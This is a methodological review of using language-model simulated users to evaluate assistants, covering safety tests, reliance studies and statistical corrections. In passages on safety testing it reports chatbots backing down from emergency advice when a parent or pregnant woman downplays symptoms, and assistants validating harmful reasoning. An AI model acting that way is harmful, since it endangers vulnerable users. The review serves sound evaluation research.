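Simulator errors can also make a conversation fail. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, reviewers found simulator errors serious enough to prevent success in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline ones. The rate was much lower in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), at 4 of 194 conversations. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), half of the simulator's errors in failed conversations involved drifting from the goal by skipping a step, doing things out of order or falling back on a second choice too soon.

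Simulators also misrepresent which problems are common. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the real ones. A team that set its priorities from the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's errors and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

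Satisfaction is the hardest of the three to estimate. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as the human participants, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were too high by 55%. The automatic success check is also a poor measure of satisfaction, since people judged 71% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. Some of them were probably wrong, because they couldn't see the database, but a customer who wrongly thinks the problem is solved may still be satisfied at the time.

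Fine-tuning may improve simulated ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, which people had rated for *SimulatorArena* (2025). Ratings from simulators trained to give feedback correlated better with people's ratings than those from prompted models did, but could still be far too high on average.

A more direct test would check whether simulated users become less satisfied when an assistant gets worse. Google Research's *ConvApparel* randomly assigned people to a helpful shopping assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one and recorded their reactions, from satisfaction to annoyance. If simulated users track what people think, their satisfaction should fall by about as much as people's when they use the same two assistants.

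## Safety evaluations that use simulated users

Safety teams use simulated users to test how assistants respond to self-harm, delusions and medical emergencies, because they can't recruit suicidal people to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse. But people in danger already use these products. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT. Safety teams also want to test for overreliance, which means trusting an assistant's answers more than they deserve.

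Some of these tests measure the quality of the assistant's replies, such as whether it recognises an emergency. The simulated user only supplies the messages, and a judge reads the real assistant's replies. Other tests measure the effect on the user, such as whether the person acts on a wrong answer or becomes more depressed. The result is then the simulated user's reaction, so any error in simulating that reaction is also an error in the measurement.

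*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which simulated vulnerable users scored worse on clinical questionnaires after 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots. The users were language models, so the figure shows how a model fills in a depression questionnaire after such a conversation. Real people might react the same way, but the model could also be following a stereotype of how depressed people respond, or reacting to the wording of the questionnaire.

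### Judging the assistant's replies

VERA-MH, an automated test from the mental health company Spring Health, measures how chatbots respond to suicide risk. To check the test, Bentley and colleagues wrote ten user profiles, with risk levels from none to immediate and varying willingness to discuss that risk. Three language models played these users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on points such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help.

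The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a judge model agreed with their majority view at 0.81. The researchers and the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, so outside experts might disagree with them about which replies are safe. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can apply these criteria much as clinicians do.

The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Realism matters little for judging a single reply but much more for estimating how often chatbots fail, because real users may give different hints or none.

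It is also hard to say what a realistic user looks like. *VERA-MH* (2026), the main paper on the test, notes that clinicians know therapy sessions best, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots than in therapy. Clinicians may therefore be comparing the simulated users with the wrong kind of conversation. *VeriSim* (2026), which tests medical AI on simulated patients who communicate poorly, reports an average realism rating of 4.05 out of 5 from human evaluators, but evaluators could find the patients convincing even if real patients behave differently. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated depression patients directly with human ones and finds differences that earlier research had largely missed.

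Even a measured similarity can be superficial. Suhas and colleagues report that real and synthetic therapy conversations had almost the same readability scores (89.2 and 88.1) but differed significantly in clinically important ways, such as how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress.

### Linking replies to their effect on people

Researchers can study a chatbot's effects on users without relying on simulated reactions by measuring its replies in simulated conversations, then testing on people whether such replies have those effects. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a childhood. These behaviours can be a safety problem because they may lead users to trust a chatbot too much or become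 attached to it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants. The researchers used three judge models to detect 13 behaviours in the replies and a word count to detect a 14th, the use of first-person pronouns. The most common behaviours in all four assistants were relationship-building, such as empathy and validation, and referring to themselves as "I". Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening reply in at least half of the conversations that contained them. A single-message test would have missed these cases.

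The researchers then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, people rated the first version's human-likeness at 4 out of 5 and the second's at 3.25. In random pairs of one person from each group, the person who used the first version gave the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

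This is strong evidence that the behaviours, taken together, affect how people see a chatbot. But the two versions were deliberately very different, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice the smaller differences between commercial assistants. It also didn't test whether assistants behave this way as often with real users as with simulated ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues partly addressed this last question by changing the simulated user. They tested two of the assistants with two other models playing the user, and tested GPT-4o with one user who wanted emotional support and another who was sceptical and challenging. Individual behaviours changed in frequency, but the four broad categories of behaviour stayed in the same order. The ranking therefore seems fairly robust, but the percentage of messages in which an assistant shows empathy would depend on who was talking to it.

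### Simulating reliance on an answer

Reliance is harder to simulate because it is something the user does. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured it in people with a quiz game. Players saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent or say they would look up the answer later. Players who relied on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, and those who chose to look up the answer scored zero. The points didn't affect their pay.

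In one experiment, 50 people used five agents, each answering questions on one subject: college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion or law. The agents' wording expressed high, moderate or low confidence. People relied on confident answers 83% to 90% of the time and on unsure ones 6% to 15%. They relied somewhat more on answers in mathematics and algebra than in the other subjects, even when the agent expressed the same level of confidence.

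A company would need new participants to repeat this for every version of its assistant, so simulated users would be very useful. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu tested whether simulated users could replace people. They gave language models the 90 questions from the human experiment and collected the decisions in two ways. In the first, four small open-weight models wrote either RELY or LOOK_UP. In the second, four models, most of them larger, chose between A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. They counterbalanced the letters, so A meant "rely" in one version and "look it up" in the other.

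These are some of the results, as the percentage of decisions to rely on the agent:

| Subject and agent's confidence | People | Phi 3.5 mini, written | Qwen 7B, written | Qwen 7B, A/B | Mistral Small, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, high | 90.1 | 94.8 | 5.2 | 37.1 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics, moderate | 58.5 | 94.8 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics, low | 14.6 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
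| Law, high | 83.3 | 85.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 33.4 |
| Law, moderate | 49.6 | 87.8 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| Law, low | 7.3 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 |

Phi 3.5 mini seems to be a good substitute for people when answers are confident, but it also relied on most of the unsure answers. In mathematics, low confidence reduced people's reliance by about 75 points and Phi's by about 12. A team that used Phi to test whether cautious wording prevents overreliance would have concluded that such wording barely helps.

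Qwen 7B's results depended heavily on the elicitation method. When the agents gave confident answers, it relied slightly less on the mathematics agent than on the law agent if it wrote its decision, but 37 points more if it chose between A and B. The human difference was about 7 points. The two tests also used different confidence phrases and assigned them to questions differently, so the answer format may not explain the whole change.

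Counterbalancing didn't make the A/B results match people's. Across the five subjects, the agent's confidence changed people's reliance by an average of 77 points but changed Mistral Small's by only 32, although Mistral Small had the most accurate rates overall. Before averaging, switching the letters changed its rates by an average of 7.6 points, about the size of the human difference between mathematics and law.

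### Differences between subjects

A team that only wants to know where overreliance is worst might not need the exact level of reliance. Wang and Hu therefore compared every pair of subjects at each confidence level. People relied on confident answers 2.1 points less in algebra than in philosophy. In Mistral Small's simulation, the gap was 16.1 points, an error of 14 points. Mistral Small's average error over all 30 comparisons was 8.3 points, the lowest of the four models in the A/B test.

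Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an average error of only 4.6 points, because the human differences were mostly small. A team would therefore have come closer to the human differences by ignoring the subject than by using the best simulated user. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would have differed from the first by about 3.5 points.

The 3.5 is a calculation, because nobody has repeated the human experiment. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues published overall percentages but not each participant's choices, so Wang and Hu had to treat every decision as independent, even though a cautious person probably looks up many answers. Without those records, the test also can't show much about the direction of the differences. Assuming independence, only eight of the 30 human differences were clearly different from zero, and all eight compared mathematics or algebra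 with one of the other subjects. Qwen 7B got the direction right for seven of them, but shuffling the names of the five subjects would do at least as well 10% of the time.

Wang and Hu also tested whether the models were reacting to the questions or to the agent's stated specialty. In the human experiment, the specialty always matched the question, since the mathematics agent answered only mathematics questions. For three models, they showed every question with each of the five specialties. When the answer was confident, Mistral Small relied on the agent 13.3 points more often if the agent's specialty matched the question than if it didn't.

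Averaging over all the questions would have hidden this effect. On average, Mistral Small relied on mathematics agents and law agents almost equally, with a difference of 0.4 points, because it relied on each agent more in its own subject and less in others, and these effects largely cancelled. People might well do the same, since it is reasonable to trust a mathematics specialist more on mathematics. But nobody has shown people the mismatched pairs, so the 13.3 cannot be compared with a human figure.

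Adding personas didn't solve the problem. When the prompt described the user's quiz experience, habit of checking answers and use of chatbots, Phi's average error in the level of reliance fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points. A team that chose its personas by how well they matched the overall level would have gotten worse comparisons between subjects.

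The simulated users also had no memory of earlier questions, while people remember how an agent has behaved. In another of the quiz experiments, people relied on an agent's moderately confident answers about five points more often when the agent was usually unsure than when it was usually certain. A simulated user without memory can't show this difference.

All the models in the replication were open-weight, had at most 72 billion parameters and were about two years old, so current leading models could do better. The human data come from a single experiment with 50 people. But the results show that a simulated user can match people on one condition and still wrongly predict the effect of changing the wording, and that effect is usually what a safety team wants to know.

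### Simulated patients

Medical AI assistants have to understand people who describe the same condition in very different words. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test whether a system that recommends antidepressants works equally well for all of them. They built 60 medical histories using data from American health records and had GPT-4.1 express them in several styles. A patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for nerves, while one with proficient health literacy would give the drug's name and dose.

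Across 500 conversations, the system matched what patients told it to the correct medical term 47.6% of the time for patients with limited health literacy, 69.6% for those with functional literacy and 81.9% for proficient ones. Its recommendations also became less accurate as literacy fell. This problem is plausible and serious because the patients for whom the system was least accurate resemble those who often have the most trouble getting care.

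The size of the gap is much less certain. Two human annotators, one with a psychology degree and one a nurse, checked that the simulated patients stated their assigned facts correctly and spoke in the assigned style. These checks don't show that real patients with limited literacy talk this way, and Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared the conversations with real ones. If GPT-4.1's simulated patients are vaguer than real ones, the measured gap will be too large. GPT-4.1 also ran the system, so the two may share weaknesses, although the system never saw the patients' hidden profiles.

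The annotators also had trouble spotting subtle mistakes. When the researchers replaced some facts with similar but wrong ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension", the annotators' agreement fell from 0.73 to 0.30. A simulated patient could therefore describe the wrong illness without a reviewer noticing.

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (November 2026) tried to make simulated patients more realistic by modelling why they behave as they do. Their system starts from 516 published psychotherapy cases and represents each patient as a network of causes. For instance, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse. One model builds the network and another plays the patient. Training rewards conversations from which the first model can reconstruct the original network.

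Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from SimAI and three earlier simulators. They rated SimAI highest on average for authenticity (4.60 out of 5), but below the best of the other three for staying in role (3.87 against 4.47). Li and colleagues then had 42 simulated vulnerable users hold long conversations with three assistants. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best safety scores and GPT-4o the worst. The assistants' failures, which included agreeing with harmful reasoning, resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users themselves.

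That resemblance supports using SimAI to look for failures. The realism ratings give weaker support to its safety scores, because the professionals questioned the simulated patients as a therapist would, while the safety test used long conversations with a chatbot. The training method checks only that a patient's behaviour fits the network, not that the network explains a real person. Li and colleagues accept this limitation and say their safety estimates depend on how valid the simulated users are and how much real behaviour they cover.

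### Finding a fault and certifying safety

Simulated users are much better at showing that an assistant is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a lung screening service in India. Local staff compared the personas with real conversations and asked for changes until they judged the personas representative. The researchers also told the simulated users to push back, because simulators are too cooperative by default, as Zhou and colleagues found with τ-bench customers.

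The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without giving any new information. One mother said her child, who had an ear infection, now had a bad headache and was sensitive to light. These can be signs of meningitis, but the chatbot agreed that she could wait until the morning because it was late. Another chatbot accepted a pregnant woman's explanation that her baby was moving less because babies sleep a lot.

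Some of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the test, which benefits if such tests find problems. But readers don't need to trust the company or its personas to see the faults. A worried mother could easily write those messages, and the chatbot's reply could lead to a child's death.

The judge also has to be right that the reply is harmful. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately stay with a distressing memory. Three of the models told patients "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies. A general safety test could easily have rewarded this reassurance, which would be kind in most conversations but interrupts this treatment. Two judge models disagreed about many replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 396 that GPT-5.4 approved. No clinicians rated the replies, so the exact number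 of failures is uncertain.

A test that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds a failure. Suppose a team simulates 500 independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in less than 0.6% of conversations like these.

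The limit applies only to the kinds of users in the simulation. For real users, the failure rate is:

*simulated share × failure rate there + missing share × failure rate there*

Suppose 10% of real behaviour never appears in the simulation, perhaps because no persona plays down its symptoms, and the assistant fails in 20% of those cases. The true failure rate is then at least 0.1 × 20% = 2%, more than three times the calculated upper limit of 0.6%. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's figure had one such conversation a week, a 0.6% rate would mean 7,200 failures a week and a 2% rate would mean 24,000. Running 50,000 more simulated conversations would lower the calculated limit but still wouldn't test the missing 10% of behaviour.

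The 500 conversations may also contain less information than they seem to. If they come from ten profiles, and each profile either always or never causes a failure, the team has effectively made only ten observations. Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. That limit assumes the profiles are a random sample of users, which they usually aren't, because safety teams tend to write them by hand.

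Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification or a replacement for human oversight. The arithmetic would support this warning even if every rating in their study had been perfect.

### Is it ethical to test on people first?

Someone could reasonably reply that refusing to trust simulated users is worse, because a team must then either expose vulnerable people to an untested assistant or release it without a test. Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which only 16% of studies of large language model chatbots had rigorously tested whether the chatbots worked clinically. They argue that a mental health assistant should pass synthetic tests before it reaches a clinical trial, just as a drug is tested on cells and animals before it reaches people. They call these tests a precondition for trials, not a substitute for them.

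Critics can object that testing language models on conversations written by language models is circular. Suhas and colleagues answer that experts checked their synthetic conversations, and that the correct replies come from outside sources such as diagnostic manuals and treatment guidelines. This answer works well for tests that measure replies. A guideline can show that a chatbot should have sent a child to hospital, whether a real or a simulated parent described the symptoms. But it can't show how often parents play down symptoms, or whether they would have followed the advice. The comparison with drugs has the same limit, since a drug that passes its laboratory tests still has to go through trials on people.

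The ethical argument for starting with simulations is strong when the danger is suicide or delusion, and a team can supplement the simulations by having clinicians play the users. The argument is much weaker for overreliance, because the quiz experiments put nobody at risk and needed only 50 people each. A team that wants to know whether a new wording makes people trust wrong answers can usually test it on real people.

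## Designing a pre-test that the question format cannot decide

A simple way to check a test is to compare a product with itself, because a sound test should rarely find a difference. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) tried this with 50 paraphrases of a sentence about wanting to buy sneakers. Ten language models played shoppers, each with a persona of five demographic details, and answered yes or no when asked if they would also be interested in the product. The researchers split the paraphrases into two groups and compared them as if they were rival messages. Standard statistical tests should have found a false difference in 5% of runs, but in some settings they found one in more than 80%.

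One of these tests, the sign test, counts how many personas lean toward each message and calculates how often coin flips would produce such a lopsided count. With five wordings per message and five answers to each wording, its false alarm rate for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model rose from 20% with 10 personas to 59% with 50.

### Why more personas don't help

The sign test treats every persona as a separate piece of evidence. But all the personas read the same wordings, and a paraphrase that sounds more enthusiastic can raise interest in many of them at once. If one group contains more of these paraphrases, most personas will lean toward it for the same accidental reason. In the nine models that didn't answer yes every time, Helm and Priebe estimated that 9% to 48% of the variation caused by wording was shared across personas.

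To see how much this matters, suppose each answer is a sum:

*answer = message average + persona's general leaning + wording shift + noise*

Each message has *M* wordings, and each wording has its own shift, with a standard deviation of σ<sub>w</sub>. The same *N* personas answer once per wording, so their general leanings cancel when we subtract one message's average from the other's. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ<sub>e</sub>, the variance of the difference is:

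*variance = 2σ<sub>w</sub>² / M + 2σ<sub>e</sub>² / (N M)*

Adding personas shrinks only the second term. If wording shifts answers by a standard deviation of 5 points, using five wordings per message leaves a standard error of √(2 × 25 / 5) = 3.2 points, however many personas there are. The standard error is 7.1 points with one wording per message and 1.0 point with fifty.

A team can therefore get a much more precise estimate from the same budget by using more wordings. With yes-or-no answers, the noise is at most 50 points. If the team collects 5,000 answers per message from 1,000 personas and five wordings, the total standard error is about 3.3 points. If it collects the same number from 100 personas and 50 wordings, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

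The formula also explains the false alarms. With 1,000 personas and five wordings, a test that ignores wording shifts assumes a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 3.3, so it finds a difference between identical messages about 55% of the time. With 100 personas, it does so only 17% of the time. (Helm and Priebe's published equations give both messages the same wording shifts, which would cancel. In their experiment each message had its own wordings, so the shifts did not cancel.)

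Psychologists have long called a version of this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit it when they treat the particular words or pictures in an experiment as if they were the only ones possible. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to language models, where researchers can make the same error by taking one reply as typical of everything a prompt would produce.

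A team should choose which wordings to vary based on what it plans to release. In the sneaker experiment, each sentence stood for any way of saying the same thing. But if a team is choosing between two finished replies about a medicine, users will see those exact words, so it should keep the replies fixed and vary the question and the instructions around them. It should use each version of the question for both replies. A question that raises trust in both equally then doesn't affect the comparison, and the only remaining wording error comes from questions that favour one reply.

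### A test that counts wordings instead of personas

Helm and Priebe's solution is a sign-flip permutation test, which treats each wording as one piece of evidence. Suppose the team asks about both medicine replies with five wordings of the trust question. The test has four steps:

1. For each wording, average the answers over all personas and subtract the blunt reply's average from the cautious reply's. Say the cautious reply leads by 4, 7, 1, 5 and 3 points.
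2. Average these leads, which gives 4 points.
3. If people trusted the replies equally, each lead could just as easily have gone to the blunt reply. Reverse the sign of some of the leads and average them again, doing this for every possible combination of signs. Five leads have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations.
4. Count how many of the 32 averages are at least as far from zero as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

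Here only the original leads and their complete reversal give an average as large as 4 points, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Although all five wordings favoured the cautious reply, the test can't reject "no difference" at the usual 5% level, and no other result with five wordings could either. With six wordings the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and the team gets it only if all six favour the same reply. Twenty wordings have over a million combinations, so in practice a computer tries a random selection.

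When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with sneakers, this test gave a false alarm in at most 8% of runs for any model and setting in their detailed results. It also detected real differences well when there were enough wordings. When they compared sneakers with boots using 50 personas, 20 wordings per message and five answers to each, the test found a difference in every run for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model and in 67% of runs for the 8-billion one.

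Their results for five wordings are harder to accept. They report that the test found a difference in up to 67% of runs, although the exact p-value cannot be below 0.0625 with five wordings. They estimate the p-value from random sign flips, so chance may have pushed some estimates below 0.05. They also state that the test will detect any real difference if there are enough personas, whatever the number of wordings, but that can't be true at the 5% level with five wordings or fewer.

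### Choices that don't average out

Wording effects average out because the wordings are a sample of many equivalent ways to ask the same question, but models are not interchangeable in this way. In the comparison of sneakers with boots, simulated shoppers preferred sneakers with Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model and boots with Qwen's. Averaging the two results would suggest that shoppers have little preference and hide the fact that the answer depends on the model.

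*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction in general terms. Errors from wording and repeated runs shrink when a researcher averages over more wordings and runs. The effects of the model, the temperature and the scoring method remain unless the researcher repeats the whole design with other choices. If that isn't done, the paper recommends reporting these effects as a sensitivity alongside the main result.

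Several models from one company also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studied models as judges, found that treating related models as independent overstated the precision of the results by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. The same probably applies to models playing users.

The design of the persona may matter more than the wording of the instructions. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), a simulation's score varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across three phrasings of the same instructions. In all four cases tested, the score varied more across four designs of simulated participant than across the phrasings.

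A team that can choose among many set-ups can easily find one that matches human data by luck. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* used 252 combinations of model, temperature, persona detail and grouping of questions to simulate 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26 in the real data, but the correlation in the simulations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

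The study then used half of the people to choose the best combination. That combination matched their correlation to within 0.003 but was off by 0.38 on the other half. Much of that error could be noise, since random halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.24. In a second test with 500 people, the best combination's match with human data fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A team that uses human data to choose its set-up therefore needs a reasonably large sample, and different people for the final check.

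### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Even a perfect average over wordings gives only the model's answer. To move it toward people's answers, a team can ask a small anchor sample of real people and simulate those same people. It then adds the average difference to the result from a much larger simulated sample:

*corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer)*

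Suppose 62% of a large simulated sample would trust the cautious reply. Among 200 real people, 48% trust it, while 60% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulated answers are 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 12 = 50%. Statisticians call this rectification, and the best-known version is prediction-powered inference.

Rectification can remove format effects as well as stereotypes. If the order of the replies adds seven points to the simulated answers, it adds them to both the 62% and the 60%, so they cancel. But the order can also affect the 200 people's answers, which the correction treats as the truth, so the team should counterbalance the order for them too.

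The team could instead ignore the simulation and report the 48%. The corrected figure is two points higher because the 200 people's simulated counterparts were two points less trusting than the large simulated sample. This could mean that the team happened to recruit slightly less trusting people, but that inference makes sense only if simulated answers tend to be higher for people who really are more trusting.

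If simulated and human answers are uncorrelated, the correction just adds noise. Its standard error, ignoring the tiny error in the large simulated average, is:

*√((0.48 × 0.52 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 200) = 4.9 points*

The 200 people alone give a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200) = 3.5 points, so the team would have done better without the simulation. In this example, the correction improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.49.

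Giving the simulated data a weight, λ, avoids this problem:

*estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the 200 − simulated average for the large sample)*

With these numbers, the estimate is 48 + 2λ. A weight of 1 gives the 50% from before, and a weight of 0 leaves the human result unchanged. The best weight is roughly the correlation between human and simulated answers, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, so is the best weight, and the standard error stays at 3.5. If the correlation is 0.3, the best weight is about 0.31, the estimate is 48.6%, and the 200 people give about as much precision as 220 would without the simulation. In general, *n* people give as much precision as *n* / (1 − *r*²) would without it, where *r* is the correlation. The team has to estimate the weight from its anchor sample, so these gains are less certain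 when the sample is very small.

### How much the correction gains

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested both versions in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, using four small models and 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers built the simulation. The weighted correction cut the error to between 3% and 5%.

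The gain in precision was much smaller. With the weighted correction, estimates from the 100 people were as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 people on average, and from 114 in the best case. With the unweighted correction, they were only as precise as estimates from 57 to 68 people. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the human answers, and the simulation added little.

Larger tests have found similar gains. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe an experiment on moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 more human decisions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language models added the equivalent of 2.6%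 to 2.8% more people when estimating averages. Conventional statistical models trained on human answers to the same questions added 7% to 12%.

Language models are more competitive with conventional models when nobody has answered the question before. In Wei and Zhu's test on self-rated health, GPT-5 mini predicted people's answers about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 of them, which is more than a product team usually has for a new question.

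A team with many questions can gain more by choosing how many human respondents to assign to each one. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight for the simulated answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. Weighted correction alone lowered the average squared error by just 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second.

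They then assigned more people to the questions where simulation helped least, with the number of people proportional to the square root of the variance left after correction. This raised the total improvement to 11.4% and 10.5%. They predicted the variance for a new question with a model trained on earlier questions that had both human and simulated answers, so a team using this method needs an archive of such questions.

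Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the simulation's bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. For a single question about two replies, they probably would be. A 10% gain on 200 people saves about 20 interviews, which hardly justifies building a simulation. The gain is more useful in a long survey that a company repeats every month.

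A correction for the whole population can also make results worse for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to the diet question, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A team that cares about a particular group needs enough people from that group in its anchor sample.

### A procedure for the team

These results suggest a procedure for the team with two replies about a medicine.

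**The team should write down its decision rule before seeing any results**, along with the main measure and the error it can tolerate, as Kutzner and colleagues recommend. For example, it might decide to adopt the cautious reply only if at least 55% of users would choose it. It should also decide what to do if the models disagree, and the sensible rule is to treat the question as open until people have answered it. If the aim is only to find failures, the averaging described below matters much less.

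**The pre-test should vary the question format on purpose.** Twenty wordings of the question, each in both orders, make 40 versions. Using two elicitation methods and three models from different companies makes 240 combinations, and 100 personas would give 24,000 answers. The team should average over order and wording, and apply the permutation test to the wordings. It should report results separately for each model and elicitation method, because averaging across them could hide a reversal.

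**The pre-test needs comparisons with known answers.** For a null comparison, the team can write many paraphrases of one reply, split them at random into two groups, and run the full analysis on them. Over many such splits, the analysis should find a difference about 5% of the time. The team also needs a comparison between replies that people are known to respond to differently, such as two from an earlier trial with real users, because a low false alarm rate isn't enough. The smallest model in the sneaker experiment gave no false alarms, but only because it said yes to everything, so it couldn't detect real differences either.

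**The team can compare the panel with simpler baselines.** One is the model's estimate of the population percentage when asked without personas, which was more accurate than Doudkin's panels that listed options. Another is the result for the last similar product. If the panel is no closer to people's answers than these baselines, the personas aren't worth using.

**The team should check the result on people.** The anchor sample should come from the product's intended users and answer about both replies, because a correction for one reply may be wrong for the other. If the team has used some people's answers to choose or train a model, it needs new people for the correction. With 200 people and a result of 48%, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 55%, so the team would have little reason to adopt the cautious reply under its rule. Telling a true share of 51% from an even split would take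 nearly 10,000 people, which is a good reason to set a rule that doesn't depend on a difference of one percentage point.

### What no design repairs

Varying the question format doesn't remove a stereotype that all the models share. A null comparison won't reveal it either, because the stereotype matters only when the two replies really differ. Hullman and colleagues cite a large replication of published experiments in which the models' answers showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people's answers had shown none.

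Human answers can correct such errors, but only for the people and the question in the anchor sample. Wei and Zhu point out that the correction doesn't fix a survey that misses part of the population or loses people who decline to answer. If suspicious users refuse to take part, the anchor sample will be more trusting than the population, and the corrected estimate will overstate trust. The correction also can't account for differences between what people say and what they do.

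Past successes also can't prove that a simulation needs no correction. Hullman and colleagues explain that even small errors can bias a comparison if they are related to what the researcher is comparing. They cite a test in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such bias when comparing two new replies, a team would have to ask people about both to learn how the model's errors differ between them.
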